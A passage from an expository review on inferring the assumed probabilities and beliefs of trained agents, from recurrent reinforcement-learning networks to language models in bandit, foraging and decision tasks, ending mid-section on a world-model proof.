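Networks didn't need belief-like activity to predict reward well. The model of the task has 25 hidden states, but networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, and their activity carried much less information about the beliefs than that of networks with 50 units. The outputs of both kinds of network would support the same as-if description. Only their activity shows that the larger networks kept track of much more of the hidden state than their predictions required.

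Accurate decoding under training conditions also doesn't show how well an agent will cope with new ones. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, recurrent agents learned to navigate with one movement gain, the setting that determines how far an action carries them, and then faced gains they hadn't encountered. A decoder located all the agents accurately from their activity at the training gain, but they differed in how well they coped with new gains. An agent that can't adjust its assumed gain will misjudge how far it has travelled, even if its beliefs were decoded accurately at the old gain.

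### Errors that come from the training settings

A network can also make systematic errors in the environment it trained in. *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues, 2025) deliberately induces such errors to model how people with schizophrenia update their beliefs. The agents were recurrent networks trained with rewards to catch bags dropped by a helicopter. The agent moves a bucket left or right in steps of 10 units along a 300-unit line, then confirms its position. Bags land around the helicopter with a standard deviation of 20 units.

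The agents trained for 25,000 rounds with the helicopter visible and 25,000 with it hidden. Each round had 200 trials, and an input told the agent which of two conditions applied. In the change-point condition, the helicopter has a 0.125 chance of jumping to a new place on each trial, so a surprising bag is a reason to move. In the oddball condition, the helicopter drifts slowly, but one bag in eight lands anywhere on the line, so the agent should ignore a surprising bag.

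Kumar and colleagues left formally fitting Bayesian models to future work, but a simplified calculation shows what such a model would predict. Suppose an observer in the change-point condition knows exactly where the helicopter was on the last trial. The table gives the probability that the helicopter has moved, depending on how far from that position the next bag lands.

| Distance of the bag from the helicopter's last position | Assumed hazard rate 0.125 | Assumed hazard rate 0.01 |
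|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 40 | 15% | 1% |
| 60 | 68% | 13% |
| 80 | 99% | 83% |

If the helicopter has moved, the best guess is that it is now where the bag fell, so the observer's average estimate should shift towards the bag by the percentage in the table. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.01 will react too little to a bag 60 units away. Similarly, in the oddball condition, an observer who underestimates how often stray bags occur will shift too far towards them.

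Agents trained to discount later rewards steeply made both errors. Agents trained with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 behaved close to optimally, moving in response to large surprises in the change-point condition and ignoring them in the oddball condition. Agents trained with $\gamma = 0.5$ moved too little in the change-point condition and too much in the oddball condition. An observer who fitted only the assumed frequency of rare events could easily conclude that these agents assumed a frequency far below the true value of 0.125, even though they had trained on that value, as the near-optimal agents had.

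Steep discounting may also produce part of this pattern without any false belief. Moving the bucket 100 units takes ten steps. A reward ten steps away keeps 60% of its value with $\gamma = 0.95$, but only 0.1% with $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent that knew the helicopter had jumped might still not find the journey worthwhile. Discounting can't explain why the same agents chased stray bags, but a researcher who left the discount factor out of the fit would have to attribute both errors to false beliefs. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that misjudging discounting can cause a similar confusion when a researcher infers rewards.

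Kumar and colleagues varied three other settings and trained 50 agents for each value. They scored each agent by how strongly it reacted to errors in the change-point condition minus how strongly it reacted to them in the oddball condition.

- Scaling down the learning signal reduced the difference. They intended this to mimic a weaker dopamine response.
- Adding random disturbances to the network's activity, to mimic a faulty working memory, pushed the difference towards zero.
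- Updating the weights after only a few steps of experience also reduced it. Lengthening the stretch of experience from 5 steps to 50 helped, but going beyond 50 did not.

Several different causes can thus make an agent worse at telling real changes from stray events. The researchers established this from behaviour alone, but they needed the networks' activity and weights to look for a mechanism. They searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same while the input does, and found that near-optimal agents had more unstable ones, from which a small disturbance grows. But the link with behaviour was weak. For the three settings where it was significant, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, so the fixed points accounted for at most 4% of the variation in behaviour.

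The comparison with people is also tentative. The researchers applied their score to existing data from 102 patients and 32 healthy participants. When they counted all errors above 20 units, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.545). When they counted only errors above 95 units, the patients scored lower (p = 0.047), but this is weak evidence because the p-value is close to the threshold and the researchers examined several ranges.

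These agents were trained and tested at the same hazard rate, so their behaviour cannot show how an agent would act if it had learned a false rate in training. Training some agents at a rate of 0.01 and testing them at 0.125 would show this. If their errors differed from those of the impatient agents, an observer would know which features of the behaviour indicate a false belief about the hazard rate.

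### A Bayesian model or a learned map?

The work on missing rewards compared networks with a Bayesian observer whose task structure the researchers supplied. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) included other kinds of learner in the comparison. They trained an agent by meta-reinforcement learning to maximise reward on a two-stage task. This training changes the weights over many episodes until the network can learn within a single episode through its activity alone.

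In the two-stage task, the agent chooses one of two actions. In a typical version, the first action usually leads to state 1 and occasionally to state 2, and the second does the reverse. One state gives a reward more often than the other, and from time to time their reward probabilities swap without warning.

Suppose the first action happens to lead to state 2, and state 2 pays out. An agent that knows the second action usually leads to state 2 should now lean towards that action. Earlier researchers saw this pattern in trained agents and took it as evidence for model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a value for each state and uses its knowledge of where the actions lead to choose between them. But an agent that uses Bayesian inference to work out which state is currently the good one would also lean towards the second action, so the pattern is consistent with both.

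A Bayesian learner who knows that exactly one state is good treats a failure in state 1 as evidence that state 2 is good, just as it would treat a success in state 2. A learner that stores a separate value for each state can lower the value of state 1 without changing the value of state 2. Ji-An and colleagues showed such differences in how agents change their preferences by plotting, for every trial, the agent's current preference against how much the outcome changed it. They measured preference as the log-odds of choosing the first action.

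The trained agent's plot resembled that of a Bayesian model with a single changing quantity, and did not resemble that of either model-based learner the researchers compared it with. The resemblance came from training, since the agent matched no known model before training converged. The method does not always find a Bayesian observer. When the researchers fitted a one-unit network to a monkey's choices in a simpler reversal task, the network's plot looked more like model-free reinforcement learning, which updates the values of actions directly from rewards. Failures moved the monkey towards indifference instead of towards the other option.

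The agent matched the Bayesian model closely but not exactly. In that model, the current preference and the latest outcome fully determine the change in preference, so each type of outcome gives a single curve. The agent's plot had several parallel lines where the model gives one. The same preference could change slightly differently depending on the history that led to it, which means that the agent's activity retained some information about that history. A standard fit to the agent's choices would probably treat these small, systematic deviations as noise.

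Ji-An and colleagues needed only the agent's choice probabilities for this conclusion, not its internal activity, but an observer of an animal can't see even those probabilities directly. In the team's animal experiments, small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to predict choices better than standard models did. The conclusion concerns the kind of strategy the agent uses, and doesn't establish which hazard rate the agent assumes or whether that rate would carry over to a task where the states switch more often.

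### Finding inferred beliefs inside a network

Inverse rational control goes further in both respects, because it estimates the assumed rates and reconstructs the belief that an agent with those assumptions would hold at each step. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) combines this with recordings of neural activity. The method first fits a model to behaviour alone, as usual, then searches the activity for signs of the beliefs the model implies, of how they change with new evidence, and of how they lead to actions.

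The task is a version of foraging at two boxes. The forager in the earlier test had the food rates right, but in the version with coloured hints, Wu and colleagues gave their simulated agent rates that really were wrong:

| | True value | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that food appears, box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Probability that food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Probability that food vanishes, box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
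| Probability that food vanishes, box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If we ignore the coloured hints, this agent assumes that box 1 is more likely than not to contain food four steps after being emptied, when it actually takes five. If the agent leaves the box alone for a long time, it puts the chance of food at 67% instead of 75%. It therefore overestimates the chance of food at first and underestimates it later. It also assumes the colours are more reliable than they are. Wu and colleagues report that they recovered the agent's assumptions and rewards, but the agent was a planner with softmax choice, not a neural network.

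Pitkow, one of the researchers on the 2020 work, says they trained an artificial neural network on a generalised version of the task, analysed its behaviour to find its "rational thoughts", and then recovered the neural properties that implemented them. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* also reports that the method recovered the internal models and reward functions of simulated agents that performed suboptimally.

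How impressive this result is depends on where the network's assumptions came from. If researchers train a network to copy a planner with chosen rates, they know the right answer, and it lies inside the family of models they search. If they train a network only on reward, it may follow a strategy that no model in the family matches, and they have no true assumptions to compare with the estimates. A claim to have recovered an internal model makes most sense if the researchers knew the answer in advance. The result is therefore safest to read as a test of the method on agents with known assumptions, not as evidence that reward training usually produces agents of this kind.

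The neural part of the method adds a check that behaviour can't provide. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow explains that the modelled thoughts and the brain's representation of them should change in parallel. Testing this is more demanding than decoding a belief at each moment, which Hennig and colleagues could do even with random networks. If the part of the activity that encodes the belief changes as Bayes' rule requires, independently of the rest of the network's activity, then the network is doing something like the inference the model describes.

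Activity could also help distinguish explanations that predict the same actions. The gambler who assumes a hazard rate of 0.1 and the one who forgets 30% of the evidence switch on the same loss, but after many wins in a row, the first is about 87% sure before each pull and the second about 96%. If both were networks, a researcher could compute the beliefs each explanation implies and test which set better matches the activity in new records. This would take careful measurement because the two sets of beliefs rise and fall together, and a good match with one would still not show that the network uses that signal to choose.

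### A forager with too large a world to solve

Inverse rational control requires a planning problem that a computer can solve, which rules out many of the environments researchers now use to train agents. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of these environments, ForageWorld. The agent explores an arena of 96 by 96 squares, with a new layout each episode, and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It must find cows to eat and water to drink, get enough sleep and avoid predators. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

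The researchers trained recurrent networks with 512 units using reward, then froze the weights and observed the agents in new arenas. The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then began to return directly to places where they had found food. A network without recurrent connections did much worse, as we would expect if the task requires memory.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a regression, based only on the agents' behaviour, to predict which food patch an agent would return to. Agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows and eaten less often, and patches they had visited recently. They avoided patches where they had met more predators. Distance to water made no clear difference.

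These preferences are reasonable responses to the environment, where eaten cows take time to return and predators tend to appear near food. An agent that avoids a heavily used patch behaves as if it assumed that food recovers slowly. But the regression gives only the direction and strength of each preference, not how quickly the agent expects food to return or whether that expectation is wrong. To work those out, a researcher would need to know how an optimal forager would behave under each possible assumption.

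The researchers also found that a decoder could use the networks' activity to estimate where an agent had been, and where it would be, up to 50 to 100 steps away. They interpret this as long-range memory and planning. But the agent's current position alone would provide some of the same information, because an agent at the eastern edge of the arena must have come from further west and can only leave in that direction. Comparing the decoder with one that uses only the agent's current position would show how much of the result depends on memory or planning.

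Whether position could be decoded also depended on the training objectives. The researchers had trained the network both to earn reward and to report its position relative to where it started. When they removed the second objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Reward alone therefore did not produce a position signal that the decoder could find, even though such a signal would help an agent forage in a large arena. The argument from training distributions describes the best policy for the task, which these agents had not reached.

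## What the method recovers from language models

Researchers who train a recurrent network on a foraging task can check the assumptions they infer against the statistics of its training data. A language model's training text has no single hazard rate to compare them with. The model also receives the task through a prompt that explains the rules and usually lists what has happened so far. An assumption inferred from its choices therefore applies to the model only under a particular prompt and sampling settings, and may change with them.

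### Choosing evidence and using it

Guiomar and colleagues designed the four-button game from the opening section to separate the skill of choosing informative presses from the skill of drawing the right conclusion from them. Only the final answer is scored. The optimal policy is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one, then name the most likely button at the end. It succeeds in 41.7% of games with two presses and 83.4% of games with fifteen, and averages 67.8% across all game lengths.

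The researchers measure where a player falls short by calculating how often the best conclusion from the results of the player's presses would have been right. The sampling loss, which comes from poor presses, is the optimal policy's success rate minus this figure. The inference loss, which comes from poor conclusions, is this figure minus the player's actual success rate. People succeeded about 61% of the time, and their shortfall from the optimal policy consisted of a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8.

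The researchers tested 28 language models. They tested eight of these with both limited and extended reasoning, in which the model writes much more before it answers. With limited reasoning, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a sampling loss of 7.3 points and an inference loss of 15.6. With extended reasoning, these fell to 6.4 and 1.9. Across the eight models, extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. That left the models better than people at drawing conclusions, with an average loss of 2.9, but worse at choosing presses, with an average loss of 5.1.

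Too little reasoning doesn't explain the poor presses. With extended reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model with downloadable weights, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of words) before each press and only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. A false assumption could explain the poor presses, for example that unlikely buttons are more informative than they are. Guiomar and colleagues instead model the presses as imprecise choices, and the size of the loss doesn't show which explanation is right.

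### Memory, sharpness, bias and inertia

The researchers then fitted a model of an imperfect Bayesian player to each agent's choices. Relative to the other buttons, a red result makes the pressed button 1.8 times as likely to be the biased one (0.9/0.5), and a green result makes it 0.2 times as likely (0.1/0.5). An ideal player adds up the logarithms of these factors, giving every result the same weight. After $t$ presses, the fitted player gives the result of press $u$ the weight

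$$w_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \text{if } \beta > 0 \text{ (forgetful)},\\ 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0,\\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \text{if } \beta < 0 \text{ (stubborn)}.\end{cases}$$

If $h_k$ is the weighted evidence for button $k$, the player names that button with probability proportional to $\omega_k e^{\kappa h_k}$, where $\kappa$ is the sharpness of the choice and $\omega_k$ is a bias towards button $k$ regardless of the evidence. A similar formula describes the presses, in which sharpness increases during the game and an inertia term $\gamma$ multiplies the odds of pressing the same button again by $e^\gamma$. Another parameter measures how well a model avoids blocked buttons.

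| | Memory, $\beta$ | Sharpness of final answer, $\kappa$ | Inertia, $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | −0.004 | 10.5 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.081 | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, limited reasoning | −0.037 | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | −0.005 | 2.06 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b, limited reasoning | −2.337 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, extended reasoning | −0.047 | 1.60 | 0.32 |

With limited reasoning, gpt-oss-20b behaved as if the second result counted 10% as much as the first, and the third 1%. With extended reasoning, it used all the results almost equally. Extended reasoning also greatly increased sharpness. If the evidence makes one button four times as probable as another, the model fitted to GPT-5 favours it by about 2.5 to 1 with limited reasoning and 17 to 1 with extended reasoning. Differences in sharpness accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss between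 models.

People's slight forgetfulness resembles the behaviour of someone who remembers everything but expects the biased button to move on about 6% of presses. But the button never moved within a game, and the researchers did not fit an expected rate of change, so the study doesn't measure assumptions about change.

The bias parameters are similarly ambiguous. With limited reasoning, the smaller GPT-5 mini had a final-answer bias of 47% towards button A and 6% towards button D. These weights enter the formula just as prior probabilities would, so the fit can't distinguish a model that tends to output the letter A from one that acts as if A is usually the biased button. Renaming the buttons halfway through a game would help separate the two, because a tendency to output a letter should stay with that letter, while a belief about a button should follow the button to its new name.

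Guiomar and colleagues report successful parameter recovery, but warn that memory is only weakly identifiable for agents that choose almost at random. The smaller version of Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human choices, was one such agent, with a sharpness of 0.006. Five reds in a row from one button would raise its odds of naming that button by less than 2%. Its final answers would be nearly the same whether it remembered every result or none, so we can infer almost nothing about its memory from them.

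Fitting the optimal policy is a harder test because that policy lies outside the fitted family. The optimal policy has no inertia, but the fit gave it an inertia of 0.65, which nearly doubles the odds of repeating a press. The fitted model makes early presses more random than late ones, whereas the optimal policy is precise from the start, and the inertia term may be compensating for this mismatch. The same mismatch could produce small inertia values in fits to other agents.

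For every agent, the fitted model predicted new choices better than a baseline that used only how often the agent chose each button. Because that baseline ignored the evidence, the comparison doesn't rule out other accounts of memory. Simulated games provide more support, since their inference losses had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the real agents. The correlation for sampling losses was weaker, at 0.75.

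### Looking inside gpt-oss-20b

If the fitted memory resembles something inside the model, the model's activity should change when the fitted memory does. Guiomar and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b by recording its residual stream, a list of 2,880 numbers that each of the model's 24 layers reads and updates. They recorded 50 games with limited reasoning and 50 with extended reasoning, and averaged the activity over the last five reasoning tokens before each choice.

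A simple decoder could predict the model's choice from this activity, explaining more than 80% of the variance at the best layers. However, the reasoning often ends by naming the choice. One published example ends "Return C", so a decoder could succeed just by detecting the letter. Decoders trained on limited reasoning failed on extended reasoning and vice versa, which suggests that the model represents the choice differently in the two conditions.

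The more relevant result comes from a single game in which the evidence first favoured button C, then button A from about the eleventh press. For limited reasoning, the fitted parameters predict that the model will stay with C, and its activity stayed close to the average pattern for choosing C. For extended reasoning, they predict a switch to A, and the activity was briefly closest to the pattern for B before reaching the pattern for A by round 14.

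This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. To show that the model uses this activity to choose, they would have to change the activity and see whether the choice changed. Since the activity comes from the end of the reasoning, it may just reflect a conclusion the model has already written down.

### Rigid choices in a stable world

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a two-armed bandit presented as a search for gold on planets X and Y. Each model played 200 runs of 100 choices in every condition.

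When both planets paid out 25% of the time, the models almost always chose planet X first and then tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After a failure, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%. When one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models usually found the better one and stayed there.

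Staying with one planet looks like the behaviour of an agent that assumes the world is stable, which it was in this task. With equal payout rates, every policy earns the same on average, including staying put. With unequal rates, Gemini's best setting earned 74 rewards per run, when always choosing the better planet would earn about 75. To find out whether the models would stay too long after a change, the researchers would have had to swap the payout rates.

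The learning model combined softmax choice with the simple reinforcement learning rule that Guo and Yu fitted to their students' choices. Its fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33. The inverse temperature, which measures how consistently the agent picks the option it values more, was almost always close to 5, the highest value the fit allowed.

Wang, Ward and Zhang interpret this as real determinism rather than an effect of the limit on inverse temperature. A calculation casts doubt on that. When both planets give a reward 25% of the time, a model that has stayed on X should value it at about 0.25 and the untried Y at 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, it would still choose Y about 22% of the time, far more often than DeepSeek or Gemini switched. The fitted model therefore can't produce behaviour this rigid without a higher limit or a tendency to repeat the last choice.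 Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding such a tendency to test whether the fitted model is wrong.

The fitted learning rates are not evidence of an assumption about whether payout rates change either. With a constant rate of 0.2, an outcome from ten visits ago has only about 11% of the influence of the latest one, which would make sense if payout rates might have changed since. Yet the models hardly ever checked the other planet. Repeating the last choice explains both this rigidity and the poor fit without any belief about change.

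### Failing to report a change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as agents in an environment that does change. In each of the 256 episodes, the agent has a job in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity and must choose one of four actions for each case in a series. Each case is described by a set of numbers, and a hidden rule determines how a few of them affect which action is best. The agent can also invent test cases and see how much each action would earn. Partway through the episode, the rule changes without warning. One number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to have the opposite effect.

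Each agent reported which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall, 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. Six of the eight models had learned to do better than chance before the change. Their scores dropped by an average of 26.9 points immediately after it and never fully recovered.

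An agent that assumes the rule is permanent would give identical answers, but so might one that expects change and doesn't investigate. After the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated on average fewer than one of its earlier tests per episode. The payoffs from its decisions could warn it that the rule had changed, but it had little direct evidence of how. An agent that never worked out the original rule might also repeat the same wrong answer.

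Agents identified the replaced number but missed the reversed one in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in 4.1%. They may act as if the direction of an effect is more permanent than its relevance. But to get credit for spotting a reversal, an agent must identify the direction correctly both before and after the change, which is harder than spotting a replacement.

Wang, Lai and colleagues counted these failures but did not fit an assumed rate of change. A researcher who wanted to fit one would have to calculate, for each possible rate, how soon an agent assuming that rate should retest the rule when payoffs fall. The timing of the agents' actual tests would then be evidence of the rate they assumed. The researcher would also have to model how well each agent designs its tests, because poor exploration caused much of the difficulty. Keeping the results of past cases in the agents' view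 improved average scores by 9.4 points, while removing the change improved them by 6.2.

### A failed key and a known prior

A single failure may be bad luck or a sign that something has changed. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which the right balance between these explanations is known exactly. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In a fraction $\nu$ of cases, the lock has changed, so the key never works and a different tool, such as a hammer, does. After $k$ failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

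$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that a particular lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better choice if this probability exceeds 44%, so an optimal player switches to it after two failures.

The researchers trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. For locks that change 5% of the time, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, nearly the same as the scripted player. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the models for winning, these probabilities were 10% and 77%.

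If these probabilities are the model's beliefs, solving the formula for $\nu$ gives the share of locks the model assumes have changed. The 10% gives a share of about 2% and the 77% gives about 12%, so no single assumed rate fits both. Softmax choice explains them better. If the model still assumes the correct 5% and chooses according to the chance of winning, a temperature of 0.19 predicts 10% and 76%. Reinforcement learning may therefore have changed how the model acts on its assumption rather than the assumption itself.

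The match is weaker for locks that change 30% of the time. After one failure, the same temperature predicts a 90% probability of switching, but the actual figure was 84%. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared the models' choices directly with the exact probabilities instead of fitting an assumed rate. They found that reinforcement learning moved the choices towards the best action and away from the probabilities.

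They also trained models on games in which most players kept using the key until it had failed four times, although the locks changed as often as before. When players in the training games switched in only one of every 232 decisions after two failures, the models switched about as rarely. An observer who assumed this behaviour reflected a belief would infer that the models assume that about one lock in 5,800 has changed, when the true figure was 5%. A model trained to imitate players can therefore copy their habits even when those habits give a false picture of the environment.

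Reinforcement learning did not correct these habits with the usual amount of training, because a model has to try the hammer and win before training can reward it for switching. When switching was a little more common, some runs learned it and others didn't, even with the same settings. Of 210 runs, 138 didn't learn to switch for any of the nine kinds of obstacle, and 53 learned to switch for all nine. Two models trained in the same environment can therefore appear to hold opposite assumptions because one of them happened to succeed early.

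### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, fit a belief to a model's choices. The belief is about a particular case rather than how the environment changes. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to screen for kidney disease. If it recommends screening when the instructions set the threshold at a 20% chance of disease, but not at 33%, it acts as if the chance is between the two.

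The same decision can take other forms. A bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the chance of disease is above 33%. The same threshold applies to screening if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. If a model has one belief about the patient, that belief should explain its answers to all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder asked 16 such questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. Besides kidney disease, the models judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and predicted the results of social science experiments. For each case, the method infers a single number $z$ between 0 and 1. For decisions with a stated or implied threshold $t$, one version of the method gives the probability $P$ of a yes as

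$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = c + k\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right].$$

Here $k$ measures how sharply the model responds to its belief, and $c$ measures how far its actual threshold is from the one in the instructions. The method infers $z$ from some of the answers and uses it to predict the rest. It scales $z$ to match the model's stated probability on average.

For the most capable of the nine models, the method ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained about 60% to 90% of the variance. It did much worse on weaker models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

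Smolin and Wilder then tested whether the relationship between belief and choice holds in new settings. They fitted $c$ and $k$ on two of the three versions of the decision and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and combined both tests. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when $c$ and $k$ were fitted to the same setting.

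This is partly because weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent decisions. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend screening, even when both decisions implied the same threshold. An observer who saw only the bets would underestimate the probability the model assigned to the disease. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could also explain this, and that such framing effects were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison.

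This is good evidence that a single belief can summarise a capable model's answers about a case, but it doesn't show why the model holds that belief. To infer an assumption about the disease, a researcher could change one detail of the profile, such as the patient's age, and measure how far $z$ moves. Measuring an assumption about change would require another experiment, in which evidence about a patient can go out of date.

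### Prompts, temperature and written reasoning

Changing the prompt can make the same model look like a different kind of learner. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The language model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to the model's choices.

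The researchers compared three learning models with a strategy that doesn't learn. Reinforcement learning repeats choices that have been rewarded. Fictitious play predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. Influence play also anticipates how the opponent will react to the player's own moves. The researchers then simulated the best-fitting model to see whether it would choose to work as often as the real player did.

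| Player | Best-fitting learning model | Rounds worked | Rounds worked in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% |
| DeepSeek, ordinary prompt | Reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% |
| DeepSeek, told to predict | Fictitious play | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict | Influence play | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | Influence play | 34% | 32% |

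With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 almost always shirked. Given the real history, reinforcement learning predicted their next choice better than the alternatives, but in simulation it produced completely different behaviour. This failure resembles the one in the Centaur test, and the fitted parameters are therefore weak evidence of what these models assumed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same prompt, no learning model did better than the strategy without learning. The fit to GPT-5 was better but incomplete, since GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds and its simulated copy did so in only 43%.

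The other prompt told the language model to predict the employer's next move, and the best reply to that prediction became its choice. This prompt supplied the step from prediction to best reply that fictitious play and influence play assume, so their better fit is unsurprising. They can also fit well when the predictions are poor. Influence play was the best model of Gemini with this prompt, but Gemini predicted the employer's moves less accurately than chance.

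Sampling temperature can have a similar effect. A language model gives each possible reply a probability, and the temperature divides the log-odds between replies before the computer picks one. A reply with a probability of 55% at a temperature of 1 is chosen every time at a temperature of 0, so a slight preference can look like certainty. A reply with a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1 drops to 87.5% at a temperature of 2, and an observer might mistake the extra variation for curiosity about the alternative.

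Wang, Ward and Zhang found rigid behaviour in most of the four sampling settings they tested, but two of those settings are nearly equivalent for a choice between two letters. One used a temperature of 0, and the other used a temperature of 1 but kept only the most probable replies that together made up half the probability, which usually leaves one letter. At the most random setting, Gemini chose the better planet 65% of the time, down from 98%, and its fitted inverse temperature fell to 0.93. The researchers attribute its lower earnings to invalid replies, but they estimate that only about 2% of replies were invalid, far too few to explain a loss of 24 rewards per run.

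An experimenter can avoid this problem by directly recording the probability the model assigns to each reply, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did. That is harder when a model reasons in writing first, because the probabilities then depend on what it wrote. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect by having two models write five pieces of reasoning about each case, then asking for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A researcher who pools many runs may therefore fit a single belief to runs that reflect several different ones, and treat the differences as randomness in the model's choices.

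A model's written reasoning can also suggest explanations for its choices, which can then be tested. Guiomar and colleagues published gpt-oss-20b's reasoning for a game in which button A had shown red on three of four presses and button C on five of seven. With limited reasoning, the model mentioned only the first two reds from C and chose C. With extended reasoning, it counted the results for each button and chose A, which had the highest proportion of reds. Bayes' rule also favours A, giving it a probability of 44%, compared with 29% for C.

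The two rules would give different answers if one button had shown red on its only press and another on eight of nine presses. Comparing proportions favours the first button, while Bayes' rule gives the second a probability of about 85%. Because the model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answer, finding out which rule it follows means giving it that record and seeing which button it names.

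## Predicting an agent in environments where it was not observed

An inferred assumption can fit every recorded choice and still leave an agent's behaviour in a new environment uncertain. Suppose three gamblers assume hazard rates of 0.04, 0.1 and 0.15. On arms that pay out 80% and 20% of the time, all three leave the left arm after five wins and two losses. They then move to a casino where they know the payout rates are 60% and 40%. Each outcome is now weaker evidence, so after five wins the gambler who assumes 0.04 stays until the fourth loss, the one who assumes 0.1 until the third, and the one who assumes 0.15 until the second.

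An observer with only the old record could predict that any of these gamblers will stay after one loss and leave by the fourth, but not exactly when the gambler will leave. Even that prediction depends on the gambler expecting swaps to be as frequent in the new casino as in the old one.

### Reading a probability off a change of choice

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve enough multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its policy how its environment behaves. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the goals and infers the environment.

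The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes. An experimenter sets goals, such as reaching a state on the next step or eventually, and can combine them into sequences or offer a choice between sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible chance.

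Suppose a robot can try a sticky door as often as it likes, and the door opens 30% of the time. The robot must first turn on a green or a red light. With green, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in ten tries, and with red, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times.

| $k$ | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
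| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

As the experimenter raises $k$, the best choice changes from red to green at $k = 3$, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. Any probability between about 26% and 35% would produce the same switch. With 100 tries, the switch comes at $k = 30$, which narrows the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

A robot with a false belief would switch at a different point, and its mistake would lower its success rate more as the number of tries grew. Suppose it believes that the door opens 40% of the time. With ten tries, it still chooses red at $k = 3$ and succeeds 35% of the time instead of a possible 65%. With 100 tries, it still chooses red at $k = 39$ and succeeds about 2% of the time instead of a possible 98%. An agent that does well on deep goals therefore can't be far wrong about the probabilities those goals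 depend on.

### How failure rate and depth affect the error

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If the robot only has to achieve half the best possible success rate, it could switch anywhere from $k = 2$ to $k = 4$ with ten tries, or from $k = 28$ to $k = 32$ with 100. The general bound is

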